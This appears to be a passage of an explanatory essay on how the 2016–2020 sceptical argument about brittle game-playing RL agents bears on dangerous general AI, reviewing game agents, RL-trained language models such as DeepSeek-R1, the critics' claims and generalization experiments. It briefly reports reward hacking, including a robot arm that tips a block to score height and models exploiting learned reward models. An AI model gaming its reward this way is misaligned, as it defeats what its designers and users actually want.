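# The sceptical case from brittle game-playing AI against dangerous general AI, and how it fared

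## How game agents learn, and how language models are trained with reinforcement

Deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) trains a neural network by trial and error. The network chooses actions, some of which earn a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the network to choose rewarded actions more often. Deep RL is best known for game agents, programs that in the second half of the 2010s beat champions at Go and Dota 2 and reached the top rank at StarCraft II. Their victories raised hopes of general artificial intelligence, a system that can handle most of the tasks a person can, and questions about what such a system would mean for humanity. Between about 2016 and 2020, a number of critics replied that the agents were less impressive than they looked, because they broke down after small changes to a game, needed enormous amounts of practice, and could each play only the game they had practised.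 These critics concluded that deep RL would not produce general intelligence, and some added that fear of dangerous AI was therefore premature.

The critics' argument was about game-playing agents. Laboratories have since used reinforcement learning to train large language models, which are very different, so judging how well the argument has held up requires some knowledge of both.

### Policy, reward and episode

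In Breakout, a game for the Atari 2600 console, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to keep a ball in the air and scores points when the ball knocks bricks out of a wall at the top. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) used this game to introduce the problem that their laboratory, Google's DeepMind, was trying to solve. A person soon plays Breakout well because they already know how to bounce a ball off a wall. A game agent starts without that knowledge. It receives the pixels on the screen and the score, and it can move the joystick, but nothing in its input identifies which pixels are the ball, or even that there is a ball.

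In standard terms, the agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action, such as pushing left on one screen and staying put on another. Often the policy gives each action a probability, and the agent picks an action at random according to those probabilities. The reward is the number the agent receives after an action, here the points just scored. An episode is one complete play, from the first ball to the loss of the last one, after which the game resets.

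What the agent should maximize is the total reward over an episode and not the next point alone. Arulkumaran, Deisenroth and colleagues (2017), in *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write this total, the return, as

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where each r is the reward at one step and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return. Finding it is awkward, because rewards arrive late. A brick breaks a second or so after the paddle movement that sent the ball towards it, and the agent has made many other movements in between. Working out which of them deserves the credit is known as the credit assignment problem, and it gets worse as episodes get longer.

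### DeepMind's Atari agent

DeepMind's 2015 agent, the deep Q-network (DQN), learned to predict future reward. Its network estimates, for each joystick action on a given screen, the total discounted reward that would follow if the agent took that action and played well afterwards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally moves at random so that it keeps trying things. To make the estimates more accurate, training adds the reward received after each move to the network's discounted best estimate for the next screen, then moves the earlier estimate slightly towards that sum. Over a very large number of moves, the reward for breaking a brick in Breakout raises the estimates for the earlier movements that led to it.

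In Pong, a simple table-tennis game, the trained network estimated the value of every action at about 0.7 while the ball was still far away. When the ball came nearer and the paddle had to move up to meet it, the estimate for "up" stayed high while "down" fell to −0.9, close to the score of −1 for missing the ball. In Breakout, after about 600 episodes, the agent had found the best strategy in the game without being programmed to use it: digging a tunnel through one side of the wall and letting the ball bounce around behind the bricks.

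DeepMind ran DQN on 49 Atari games with the same algorithm, network design and settings, and reported play comparable to that of a professional human games tester. It trained a separate network from random weights for each game, so the network learning Pong could not use anything the Breakout network had learned about balls and paddles.

Researchers call this way of starting tabula rasa, Latin for a blank slate: random weights, and no knowledge from other data or other tasks.

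Comparing results across dozens of games needs a common scale, since a thousand points may be a triumph in one game and a poor start in another. The usual one is the human-normalized score:

100% × (agent's score − random play's score) / (reference human's score − random play's score)

If random play (0%) earns 2 points in a game and the human (100%) earns 30, an agent that scores 16 is at 50%, and one that scores 58 is at 200%. The scale depends a good deal on who the human is. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) use expert players' scores as the 100% mark, which makes an agent look weaker than a casual player's scores would. A "superhuman" score also applies only to the exact version of the game the agent practised.

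### From Atari to Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft

Four later systems made deep RL famous outside the field.

AlphaGo, also from DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016, and beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie the following year. Its networks learned partly from records of human games and partly by reinforcement, and they guided a search through possible continuations.

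AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, without human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues described it in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). It started with random weights and only the rules of each game. For each position, the network proposed promising moves and estimated the final result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A search used both to pick a better move than the network would have picked alone. After the game, training moved the network's proposals towards the moves the search had favoured and its estimate towards the actual result, so the next round of self-play began with a slightly stronger player. Within 24 hours AlphaZero was playing all three games at a superhuman level, and it lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, then a world-champion chess program.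 As with DQN, Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance for each game, though with nearly identical settings.

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map that each side can see only in part. After ten months of training, mostly against copies of itself, it beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to nil on 13 April 2019. Dota 2 is far more complex than Breakout. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a single game runs to about 20,000 decisions, each with 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions. OpenAI's engineers helped the system by rewarding useful steps such as gathering resources as well as winning, scripting the buying of items by hand, and restricting play to 17 of the game's 117 characters.

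AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, reached Grandmaster rank with all three of the game's races and placed above 99.8% of officially ranked human players, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Like AlphaGo, it first learned by imitating human players. The resulting agents then played in a league of rivals, each adapting to the others (DeepMind, 2019).

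### Why the results looked like steps towards general AI

Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that a Go program of grandmaster strength surprised specialists in computer games, who had expected one to be at least ten years away. In a preface dated April 2020, he describes how researchers everywhere were invited to lecture, and how audiences wanted to know whether computers had finally become intelligent.

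A more serious reason was that the new programs came from a learning procedure that depended little on which game it was given. By contrast, Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, relied on chess knowledge that people had written into it and was of no use for anything else. Silver and colleagues called their algorithm "general-purpose", and the AlphaStar work presented its methods as applicable in principle to other complex domains. Berner and colleagues described games as stepping stones towards solving advanced real-world problems, and thought that complex video games had begun to capture some of the real world's messiness. If the same method could master Atari, then Go, then a team game with hidden information and very long episodes, it was natural to ask what would limit it. Arulkumaran and colleagues thought deep RL would likely be an important component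 of general AI.

The word "general" has two meanings here, and much of the later dispute depends on the difference. Blüml and colleagues distinguish a versatile algorithm, which researchers can apply to many tasks, from a trained agent that copes when its own task varies. DQN and AlphaZero were strong evidence of versatile algorithms but hardly any evidence of adaptable agents, because DeepMind trained and tested each network on the same game.

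### Language models trained with reinforcement

Language models are trained differently, starting with pretraining, which involves no game or reward. Engineers take a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and train a network to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe pretraining as a kind of imitation of the people who wrote the text.

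The finished network already has the form of a policy, though, because it returns a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, much as a game agent returns probabilities for its moves. Reinforcement learning can therefore train it directly. In the simplest arrangement, as Zhang and colleagues set it out, the prompt is the state, the whole response is one action, and the episode ends with the response. The reward is a score for that response. Episodes are longer when the model works as an agent, searching the web or running code and receiving the results before it continues. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system as a language model plus a "harness", ordinary program code that calls the model, runs the tools its output specifies and passes the results back to it.

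The Chinese company DeepSeek described one such training run in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). It began with a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program can check. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem. A rule-based checker rewarded correct answers and, to a small extent, layout. Each attempt's grade was its reward minus the average for the 16, divided by their standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the right ones get about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, and training makes attempts like the right ones more likely and attempts like the wrong ones less likely. When all 16 fail in the same way, the grades are all zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so the model's initial ability matters a good deal.

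DeepSeek-AI called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers also grew longer, and it began checking its own work and trying alternative approaches, none of which the engineers had demonstrated to it. However, its output was hard to read, it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same line of reasoning, and it was weak at ordinary writing.

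The full DeepSeek-R1 went through more stages of training to fix this. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes them in its later versions. The engineers first trained the base model on a few thousand worked examples in a readable, conversational style, then used reinforcement on problems with checkable answers. Next they had the model generate many answers, kept the best, added other kinds of text to make a set of roughly 800,000 examples, and trained the model to imitate them. In a last round of reinforcement, they rewarded correct answers as before and added scores from other neural networks that rate how helpful and harmless a response is. DeepSeek-AI deliberately did not use such networks to score the reasoning problems, because it had found that a heavily trained model learns to exploit their weaknesses, whereas a check of the final answer still rejects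 a wrong sum.

The "Zero" in R1-Zero refers to the absence of human-written solutions between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Unlike AlphaZero, which began with random weights and the rules of a game, R1-Zero began with a pretrained network, and its starting score of 15.6% came from that pretraining. A language model trained with reinforcement learning begins as a model of what people have written on practically every subject. AlphaGo and AlphaStar fall somewhere in between, since they also learned from people first, but each only from records of a single game.

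The sceptics called game agents brittle because a change to the game that a competent human would barely notice, or would even find helpful, could ruin the play of an agent that had mastered the original. They objected that the agents needed far more experience than a person to reach the same skill. They also called the agents narrow because skill at the game they had trained on did not carry over to a different one.

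## The sceptical argument step by step, and who made which part

The critics made their case in blog posts, interviews, a long paper and a few popular books, and they seldom set it out in order. Written as a chain of reasoning, it has five steps:

1. Game agents are brittle, sample-hungry and narrow.
2. These failings show that the agents learn surface regularities of the game they practise, and not concepts such as "wall" or "opponent".
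3. The fault lies in deep RL itself, so more of it (larger networks, longer practice) will not produce general agents.
4. Only a general and robust agent would be dangerous.
5. Deep RL therefore gives little reason to fear dangerous AI.

The steps need different kinds of support. Experiments can settle whether game agents are brittle, but it is harder to establish why. Whether more deep RL would fix the brittleness is a forecast. The claim that only a general agent would be dangerous doesn't depend on how agents are trained, so a person could accept all the earlier steps and still reject it.

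Few people made the whole argument. The critics who studied game agents most closely said little about danger, while the best-known people who called fear of AI premature mostly relied on other evidence, such as image classifiers, school science tests and computers' lack of common sense.

The sceptics were arguing against a more excited view of AlphaGo, which spread as soon as the program beat Lee Sedol. Conn (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Fears*, collected reactions for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Victoria Krakovna, a machine learning researcher and co-founder of the institute, noted that AlphaGo combined existing components, and thought general AI might need fewer further breakthroughs than people had believed. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, said the techniques "may be more powerful than we thought". Yet Conn also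 reported that AI researchers did not expect AlphaGo to lead soon to the destruction of humanity. The two sides disagreed about how far off general AI was, but largely agreed that a Go program was not a threat.

### Irpan: deep RL does not work yet

Alex Irpan, a member of the field who worked on robotics at Google, made the most detailed complaint. His long blog post *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (February 2018) documented all three failings. On sample hunger, he pointed out that one of the best agents then available needed about 83 hours of play to reach human level on a typical Atari game, which most people pick up in minutes. On narrowness, he observed that nobody really expected an agent trained on one Atari game to transfer to another.

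He illustrated brittleness with an experiment of his own. He and his colleagues took a simple two-player game with a known perfect strategy and trained a network to play one side against a perfect opponent. The network became very good, but its performance dropped when they gave it an opponent that made mistakes, which should have made the game easier. Another group had trained pairs of agents to play laser tag in five runs that differed only in their starting random numbers. Agents that had trained together chased and shot at each other, but agents from different runs did not when the researchers paired them.

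Irpan also complained that training was unreliable even when the task stayed the same, a point missing from most later versions of the argument. Three of his ten identical runs failed on a very easy exercise, balancing a simulated pendulum. By the standards of the field, he wrote, "a 30% failure rate counts as working".

He attributed much of this to overfitting, meaning that an agent adapts to accidental details of the one environment it trains in. That comes close to the second step of the argument, but he did not take the third. "I see no reason why deep RL couldn't work, given more time," he wrote, and he listed several ways it might improve. He said his optimism about the long term outweighed his pessimism about the short term.

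Irpan also offered no reassurance about dangerous AI. Much of his post concerns agents that earn their reward in ways their designers never wanted. In one case, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. To encourage lifting, they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent learned to tip the block over instead. Irpan said he was sick of stories about paperclip optimizers, hypothetical superintelligent machines that convert the world into paperclips, but only because nobody needed to speculate that far when "present-day examples happen all the time". He saw such behaviour as an everyday nuisance, while people who worry about advanced AI regard it as an early sign of the problem they fear.

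### Marcus: the trouble lies in deep learning

The psychologist Gary Marcus went further in his 2018 paper *Deep Learning*, which lists ten shortcomings of deep learning in general and uses game agents as one example among several.

Marcus began with the tunnel that DeepMind's agent dug in Breakout. According to a widely shared video of its training, the system "realizes" after 240 minutes that tunnelling is the best technique. Marcus replied that the system had no idea what a tunnel or a wall was, and "has just learned specific contingencies for particular scenarios". His evidence was a set of tests in which a trained agent failed after small changes to Breakout, such as moving the paddle or adding a wall in the middle of the screen. He thought people were making a mistake that psychologists who study animals call overattribution, which means crediting a creature with a concept when a simpler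 explanation accounts for its behaviour.

This is the move from the first step to the second, and it has some force. Somebody who understands walls can apply that understanding to any wall. If an agent copes with the usual wall and fails when a different one appears, then what it learned was tied to the usual layout. But the inference isn't conclusive. An agent might track walls accurately and still choose bad moves in the new layout because it was never trained to choose good ones there. Its behaviour alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

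To explain the failings, Marcus went back to an experiment he had run in 1997. He trained small neural networks to take in a number and return the same number. The numbers were in binary, as rows of ones and zeros, and the training examples were all even. The networks then handled some new even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one. Given 15 (1111 in binary), a network returned 14 (1110). Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so no training example had a 1 as its last digit. Adding more units or layers did not help. A person shown the same examples would probably have worked out that the answer is always the number given, and applied that rule to 15.

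Marcus concluded that neural networks do well on cases that lie among their training examples and badly on cases outside them. He thought this explained most of the other problems. A network takes huge amounts of data to train because the examples have to cover the whole area where it will work, and it fails to transfer because a new task lies outside that area. More practice at the same game would not fix this. He also had evidence from systems that don't use reinforcement learning. When Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a distracting sentence to the passages in a reading test, the average accuracy of sixteen neural networks fell from 75% to 36%.

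So Marcus did hold the third step, but he blamed deep learning. He did not want researchers to abandon it. He called it "a power screwdriver" that had to be used alongside other tools, and he wanted to combine it with symbolic AI, the older tradition in which programs apply explicit rules to symbols. By 2019 he sounded harsher about deep reinforcement learning. He discussed it in a Wired essay about the news that DeepMind had lost $572 million in a year. *DeepMind Results Raise Questions* (2019), an item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarized him as suggesting that deep reinforcement learning was a dead end that took money away from worthier ideas. DeepLearning.AI replied that reinforcement learning was too new for anyone to predict its failure from slow progress.

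The 2018 paper contains only one remark about danger, in brackets. Marcus wrote that apocalyptic fears for now still seemed to be "stuff of science fiction". He gave no argument for this and did not connect it to Breakout or any other game. The remark appears in a passage about the risks of hype, where he most feared that researchers would spend years refining a limited kind of model and neglect better ones.

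### Starting from scratch, and working on the wrong problems

Andrey Kurenkov, then a graduate student at Stanford, instead blamed the way most reinforcement learning works. In The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw* (2018), he compared it to learning a board game without ever having played any game before, when a friend explains which moves are legal but not the aim or the scoring. The learner loses thousands of games over several weeks before barely managing to win. Kurenkov argued that most people would find this a ridiculous way to learn.

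He called this approach "pure RL" and traced all three failings to it. An agent with no prior knowledge needs a vast amount of experience, almost by definition. An agent that learns every skill separately also ends up with one skill and nothing to carry over to others. Kurenkov was also unimpressed by Go. The game has an enormous number of possible positions, but it otherwise suits computers, because nothing is hidden, chance plays no part, the rules never change, and a computer can simulate millions of games quickly. He thought people could "safely" dismiss any prediction of imminent general AI that rested only on AlphaGo. He proposed giving agents prior experience and instruction, as DeepMind had done when it trained the original AlphaGo on human games.

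Around 2020 Shie Mannor, a reinforcement learning researcher at the Technion in Israel, offered another explanation. In *Why does reinforcement learning not work (for you)?*, he listed five properties that an engineer would want from a real-world system. It should be able to explain its actions, cope with changed conditions, recognise when it is performing badly, fit in with other systems over its working life, and improve as it gets more data and computing power. He wrote that Go and Dota 2 were a great exercise in the last of these and "nothing more", and he blamed researchers for concentrating on that one property.

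The claim that the fault lies in deep RL itself therefore covers several opinions. Marcus thought that neural networks trained on examples lack a way to form abstractions, Kurenkov objected to starting with no knowledge, and Irpan and Mannor saw an immature technology or a badly chosen research programme. In 2018 these opinions had much the same practical implications, since the famous agents were all neural networks and most had started with no knowledge. They have different implications for language models trained with reinforcement, which are still neural networks but begin with a great deal of knowledge.

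The remedies critics propose also weaken the step from capability to danger. If general agents could come from combining deep learning with symbolic rules, or from applying reinforcement learning to a system that already knows a lot, then the limits of game agents are weak evidence of when general agents will arrive. A sceptic who concludes that nobody need worry yet also has to claim that those combinations are a long way off.

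### Who said that the fear was premature

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, came closest to making the whole argument. In *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, a Scientific American interview from the autumn of 2016, he said AlphaGo had learned from 30 million positions, whereas a student preparing for an exam cannot study 30 million past papers marked as successful or unsuccessful. He said researchers had so far built only "narrow savants", and that many fears of AI taking over were "completely overblown". Earlier that year he told Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, that superhuman play at Go does not translate into strong performance across a broad range of tasks.

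Etzioni based his points about narrowness and the need for many training examples, and his conclusion about fear of AI, partly on a game agent. He did not discuss brittleness or say that deep RL was the wrong method, and he described deep learning as unbeatable at finding patterns in large amounts of labelled data. His conclusion was also about timing. He said AI could certainly spell doom over a thousand years, and he told Carmichael that malevolent AI was a reasonable thing to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years or more.

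Etzioni based his timing largely on a survey of AI researchers. Of the 80 who replied, none expected the milestone within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, and the rest said later or never. The two articles describe the milestone differently. Carmichael describes it as superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field. In the Scientific American interview, Etzioni spoke of a computer as broadly smart as people. If the question was about superintelligence, the answers are weaker evidence of when machines might match people, which could happen much earlier.

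Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University and Marcus's co-author on the book *Rebooting AI*, reached a similar conclusion without mentioning game agents. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019), he put the chance that autonomous AI would be one of humanity's major problems within two hundred years at less than 1%. He said he would be surprised if AI matched people across the board within fifty years. He named several obstacles, saying that nobody knew how to give computers common sense, how to represent the meaning of language or images, or how learning works in general. He thought deep learning, the field's direction at the time, was not really aimed at these problems.

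But Davis thought that a machine with very limited intelligence could also be very dangerous. His example was a cheap device that copies itself, which could become a pest much as rabbits did in Australia. He was more worried about people misusing AI than about AI acting by itself. He even expected greater intelligence to help with safety, since a machine with common sense would realise there is no point in turning the world into paperclips. This almost reverses the fourth step, because it implies that a general, robust system would be easier to trust.

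Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, is another critic who shares the argument's conclusion but relies on different evidence. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, Brooks (2015) said that fears of runaway AI were "not even remotely well grounded", because people see a machine perform a task and assume it has the wider competence of a person who could do the same. His examples were chess programs that search through huge numbers of moves, which do not learn by reinforcement, and software that labels photographs. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, Brooks (2017) complained of "hysteria" about how powerful AI and robots would become and how quickly.

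Melanie Mitchell's case was broader still. Her 2019 book, *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, treats game playing as one area among several, along with image recognition, question answering and translation, according to Publishers Weekly's review. It tells of a student who thought he had trained a network to detect animals in photographs, until he noticed that it was picking out images with blurry backgrounds. The Christian Science Monitor opens with this story in an article it headlined *Fears about robot overlords are (perhaps) premature*. Blurry backgrounds are a shortcut, a cue that gives the right answer in training but isn't what the task is about. The story supports the second step of the argument, but it comes from image classification rather than game playing. Mitchell later argued against existential risk from AI in a debate with Russell, which Towards Data Science's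 *Existential risk from AI* mentions when introducing her as a leading sceptic.

The research group AI Impacts kept the two disputes separate. AI Impacts (2019) compiled published arguments that current methods would not lead to human-level AI. The group interviewed Davis for a different project. *Ernie Davis on the landscape of AI risks* (Long, 2019) describes that project as documenting the views of people who were relatively optimistic about the risks. Someone could hold one view without the other, as Irpan did.

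### What would have changed the critics' minds

Several of the critics named evidence that would count against their argument. Marcus proposed a test of general game playing in which a system has to carry knowledge from one game to the next. Learning one first-person shooter, for instance, should make it better at another with entirely different images and equipment. He said that a system that learns many games separately, as in DeepMind's Atari work, would not qualify. He also wanted to see a program that could answer open-ended questions about any video or text, one that could reason about school science, and a robot that could build tents or furniture from instructions. He doubted that any one of these would be enough.

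Irpan was waiting for an "ImageNet for control". ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. Networks trained on it were useful for many other image tasks, so an engineer could adapt one to a new problem with far less data. Irpan wanted the same for agents that act, with training on a wide enough range of tasks to produce skills that carry over to new ones. He noted that OpenAI had tried this with a project called Universe, but he had heard that it was too difficult.

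Marcus's test is whether knowledge transfers between games, and Irpan's is whether broad training gives reusable skills. Neither requires the knowledge to come from a particular source, which matters now. A model that has read millions of pages about games might do well on a new shooter because of what it read. Its success would show that a general agent is possible, but not that reinforcement learning had produced the generality.

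Etzioni used a plainer test, an eighth-grade science exam. His institute had offered $50,000 for a program that could pass it, and none of the several hundred teams that entered scored above 60% on the multiple-choice questions. He suspected that even the best entries were making educated guesses, for example by noticing that "iron" and "electricity" often occur together.

Davis said that startling progress in understanding would shorten his timeline. One sign of it would be a program that could read a simple story, or watch a film, and answer questions about it. He would reconsider whether there was a problem at all if some types of AI system turned out to have an inherent tendency to pursue malevolence or their own purposes, which he thought wildly unlikely. He added that uncontrolled development by people would worry him too.

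### Early replies

A month after Irpan's post, Richard Ngo reviewed it together with Marcus's paper and two others in *Deep learning* on the blog Thinking Complete. He accepted much of the criticism and thought several of the objections were far from being overcome. One of the other papers had tested networks on made-up commands such as "jump around left twice". The best score fell from 99.9% to 20.8% when the test commands were longer than any in training, even though the same rules generated them. Ngo had found something similar in his own project. He still expected the next breakthroughs to come from some kind of neural network, and called superhuman performance on a wide range of tasks a matter of "when, not if". He argued only briefly for that forecast, citing Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run.

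Chen Tessler replied directly to Irpan about two years after the post with *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works*, published on the same Technion website as Mannor's essay. He claimed that researchers had dealt with most of Irpan's problems. He said they had methods that needed less experience and methods that could learn from people's preferences when no reward function was available. He also said they could now train agents robust enough to generalize to new situations, citing OpenAI's work on a robot hand that handles a Rubik's Cube.

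By "works", Tessler meant that agents could find good solutions consistently. A few years earlier, some training runs would succeed while many others failed completely. That is a reply to Irpan's complaint about the pendulum, but it bears much less on the problem of an agent that can do only one thing. Tessler wrote mainly about simulated robots, and he showed that the best setting for one could be wrong for the next. A discount factor of 0.99 suited a hopping robot, for example, while a swimming one needed a longer planning horizon. Mannor saw no sign yet that the pessimists were wrong.

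### Four questions for each step

The systems that people now worry about differ so much from the agents the critics had in mind that a single verdict on each step would mislead. Four questions separate the issues:

- Was the claim true of game agents at the time, between about 2016 and 2020?
- Is it true now of agents trained from scratch?
- Is it true now of language models trained with reinforcement?
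- If it is true, does the next step follow from it?

Agents that still start from random weights are the fairest test of what the critics said about deep RL as they knew it. If those agents remain brittle after years of better algorithms and faster computers, Irpan's optimism looks misplaced, or at least premature. Language models are the better test of the disagreement between Marcus and Kurenkov. If Marcus is right, they should fail outside their training examples in much the same way as game agents, whereas if Kurenkov is right, prior knowledge should help them a great deal. Either result would be hard to interpret, because language models differ from game agents in size, data and type of task.

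The last question matters because a claim can be true without supporting the next one. If a language model is far less brittle than a Breakout agent, that removes a reason for thinking it harmless, but it does not show that the model is dangerous. And a model that fails after some trivial change can be judged safe on that basis only if an agent must be robust to do serious harm, which Davis denied.

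## Brittleness: what happened when familiar games were changed slightly

A drop in an agent's score counts as brittleness only if it follows a change that wouldn't trouble a competent person. In Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken has to cross a busy road, faster cars would lower a human player's score too, so an agent that scores less against them hasn't shown any special weakness. But if all the cars are stopped and the agent still doesn't get the chicken across, difficulty can't be the reason.

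An agent may score worse on a changed game because it is brittle or because the game has become harder, and experimenters need a control to tell which. They can train a fresh agent on the changed game, and if it learns to play well, the change did not make the game too hard. They can also draw new levels from the same generator as the practice levels, which keeps the average difficulty the same. The most direct control is to have people play both versions, as Blüml and colleagues did in 2025. The experimenters of 2017 and 2018 mostly assumed that people would cope.

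### Breakout with a moved paddle and an added wall

Marcus took his Breakout evidence from Vicarious, a Californian AI company. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained an agent on ordinary Breakout with A3C, a standard deep RL method of the time, then tested it on altered versions without further training. In one version, the paddle sat a few pixels higher than usual. In another, a wall stood in the middle of the screen and the player had to aim around it. In a third, a group of bricks vanished when the ball hit them and reappeared somewhere else.

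The A3C agent averaged 0.6 points with the raised paddle, 9.6 with the wall and 6.8 with the moving bricks. The company's system, the Schema Network, averaged 41.4, 35.2 and 21.4. It learned rules of cause and effect, such as what happens when the ball hits a brick, and used them to plan its moves. Those rules were the same in every version, so it didn't need to learn new ones.

The Breakout result is weaker evidence of brittleness than its fame suggests. Kansky and colleagues did not report the A3C agent's score on ordinary Breakout, so we can't tell how much its score fell on the changed versions. They trained it on only 200,000 frames (single images of the game), a thousandth of what later became usual for Atari agents, so it may never have mastered the original. Its scores also varied widely between episodes, and the study had no human players for comparison.

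In a fairer test, the researchers trained both systems, until they stopped improving, on a small Breakout in which bricks of six colours earned a point and bricks of two colours cost one. The colours were mixed together during training. For the test, they put the good bricks on one side and the bad ones on the other, which ought to help a player who knows which colours are good. The Schema Network aimed for the good side and had an average score of 5.8. The A3C agent showed no preference for either side and averaged −3.8.

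### Other modes of the same games

Many Atari games came with several modes, which their makers added to entertain people, not to test AI. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained DeepMind's DQN for 50 million frames on the default mode of four games, then tested it on nine other modes. As a control, they also trained fresh networks on each of those modes for the same number of frames.

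One Freeway mode differs from the default game only in that some cars speed up and slow down. Networks trained from scratch on this mode scored 29.9, close to the 31.4 that DQN reached on the default game, so the mode is hardly any harder. The agent trained on the default game scored 15.8 on it. In a Space Invaders mode where the player's shields slide from side to side, networks trained from scratch scored 754, slightly more than the 699 they scored on the default mode, but the agent trained on the default game scored only 259.

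In other modes, low scores may reflect difficulty as well as brittleness. One mode of Hero, a game about rescuing miners from caves, begins at level 5, and the agent trained on the default game had never got past level 4. It scored 82, against 1,425 for the fresh networks. Farebrother and colleagues thought it had perhaps memorized routes through the early levels, but a person who had never seen level 5 might also do badly at first. A Freeway mode with buses and faster, denser traffic was hard even for networks trained on it, which averaged 4.8. Still, an agent that only repeated one action scored 5.0, while the agent trained on the default game scored 0.2.

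The researchers also tested the Freeway agent at regular points during training. In two of the other modes, its score rose at first and then fell as it continued training on the default game. Some of what it learned early was useful in those modes, but further training replaced it with behaviour that suited only the default game.

In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) made much smaller changes to Amidar, a game rather like Pac-Man. The player earns points the first time it crosses each segment of a grid, which five enemies patrol. The researchers rebuilt the game so that they could edit the board, and marked a single segment as already filled before play began. This left the player slightly closer to finishing the level, but a trained agent earned only about a tenth of its usual reward.

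Other edits made similar changes, such as starting the player in a different place or moving an enemy a few steps along its path. After the worst of these edits, the agent mostly stood still, and it often lost without crossing a single segment. Its network also consistently predicted more reward than the agent went on to earn, so its estimates would not have warned a user that it was failing.

Witty and colleagues started the agent on a board with one segment already filled in, a position it could never have reached by playing. They did this because an agent that has practised for long enough may have visited nearly every position it can reach, so a good score from a different starting position may only mean that it has been there before.

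To check whether the edits made the game harder to learn, the researchers trained a separate agent on each kind of edited game. Those agents earned 94% of the original agent's reward with an extra segment on the board, 90% with a new starting place, 77% with segments already filled (which leaves fewer points to win) and 74% with a shifted enemy. None of these four edits made the game much harder to learn. But agents trained with enemies removed reached only 14%, so failures on that edit are difficult to interpret.

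### New levels and the number of practice levels

In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues trained agents to collect good objects and avoid bad ones in small mazes, then tested them on similar new mazes. The agents practised on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes. They all reached the best possible reward on the mazes they had practised, but their results on new mazes ranged from good to very poor. Those that had practised on only 10 mazes did badly on every type of new maze.

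Zhang and colleagues then switched half of the objects in each maze, chosen at random, from good to bad or from bad to good. No rule could predict which objects were worth collecting, so the only way to do well was to memorize each maze. With small sets of mazes, the agents still came close to the maximum reward. This shows that an agent can get a near-perfect training score without understanding the game, although it doesn't show that agents memorize when there is a rule to find.

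The study also tested common precautions against memorization, such as random starting positions and "sticky" actions, in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous move. These did not reliably prevent memorization, or even detect it.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at OpenAI measured how many practice levels an agent needs to do well on new ones in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They wrote CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a character starts on the far left and has to get past obstacles to a coin on the far right. The same generator made the practice levels and the test levels, so a difference in difficulty cannot explain a gap between them. The table gives the percentage of levels that agents solved. The simpler network has the design of the 2015 Atari agent, and the deeper one comes from IMPALA, a later DeepMind system.

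| Practice levels | Simpler network, practice levels | Simpler network, new levels | Deeper network, practice levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After practising on 100 levels, agents failed on a third of new ones, though all the levels followed the same rules. The gap between practice and new levels closed as the number of practice levels rose, and a deeper network closed it with far fewer levels. In a different game, agents moved through mazes and saw only their immediate surroundings. After practising on 16,000 mazes, they solved 99% of those and 87% of new ones. The gap disappeared at about 128,000 mazes.

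### HackAtari: making the games easier

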